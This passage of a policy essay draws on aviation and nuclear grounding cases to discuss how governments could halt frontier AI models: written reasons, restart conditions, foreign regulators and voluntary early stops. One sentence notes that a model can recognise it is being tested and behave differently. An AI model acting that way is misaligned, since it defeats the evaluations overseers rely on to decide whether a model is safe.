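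Simulator sessions with ordinary pilots could have tested the FAA's key assumption about the MAX before its second crash. Similarly, officials worried about Fable could have tried Amazon's technique on other models before ordering the halt or soon after. Unlike simulator sessions, AI tests can be unreliable because a model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so a good result should count for less than a bad one.

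The Biblis shutdown orders failed in court partly for lack of evidence about the plant. Requiring officials to give specific written reasons makes it harder for them to halt a system just because a politician wants them to. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports the lawyer Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the American government has the power to shut down frontier AI but no rules on when to use it. Publishing full reasons could teach attackers how to bypass a safeguard, so officials could give the details to the company and a court, and publish a summary.

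**Restart conditions in the order.** When the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents, its order let airlines fly the aircraft again once they had modified the battery system by a method the agency approved. Its March 2019 order grounding the 737 MAX set no conditions, which left the agency free to address computer and wiring faults it found later. A short list of conditions written at the time would have missed those faults. The 787 order largely avoided the risk of setting conditions too early because it named the part to fix without specifying the repair. An order halting an AI model could likewise name the danger, say who must approve the fix and set a date for reviewing the halt.

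Foreign regulators can challenge a regulator that is too slow to order a halt, as with the 737 MAX, or too slow to lift one, as with the DC-10. They may also copy each other's decisions without new evidence. With AI, they would often depend on the developer for information, and blocking a model in one country does not stop its use elsewhere.

**Companies that stop first.** Companies acted before regulators in both the A320 and MD-11 cases. A manufacturer or operator often knows about a fault first, so regulators should make it easy to stop early. AI companies have a reason not to stop early, since O'Brien and colleagues expect customers to move to competitors when a model goes offline. A company can also avoid a stricter order by offering to act voluntarily, as happened at Davis-Besse. EASA prevented this with the A320 by making Airbus's instructions binding the same day.
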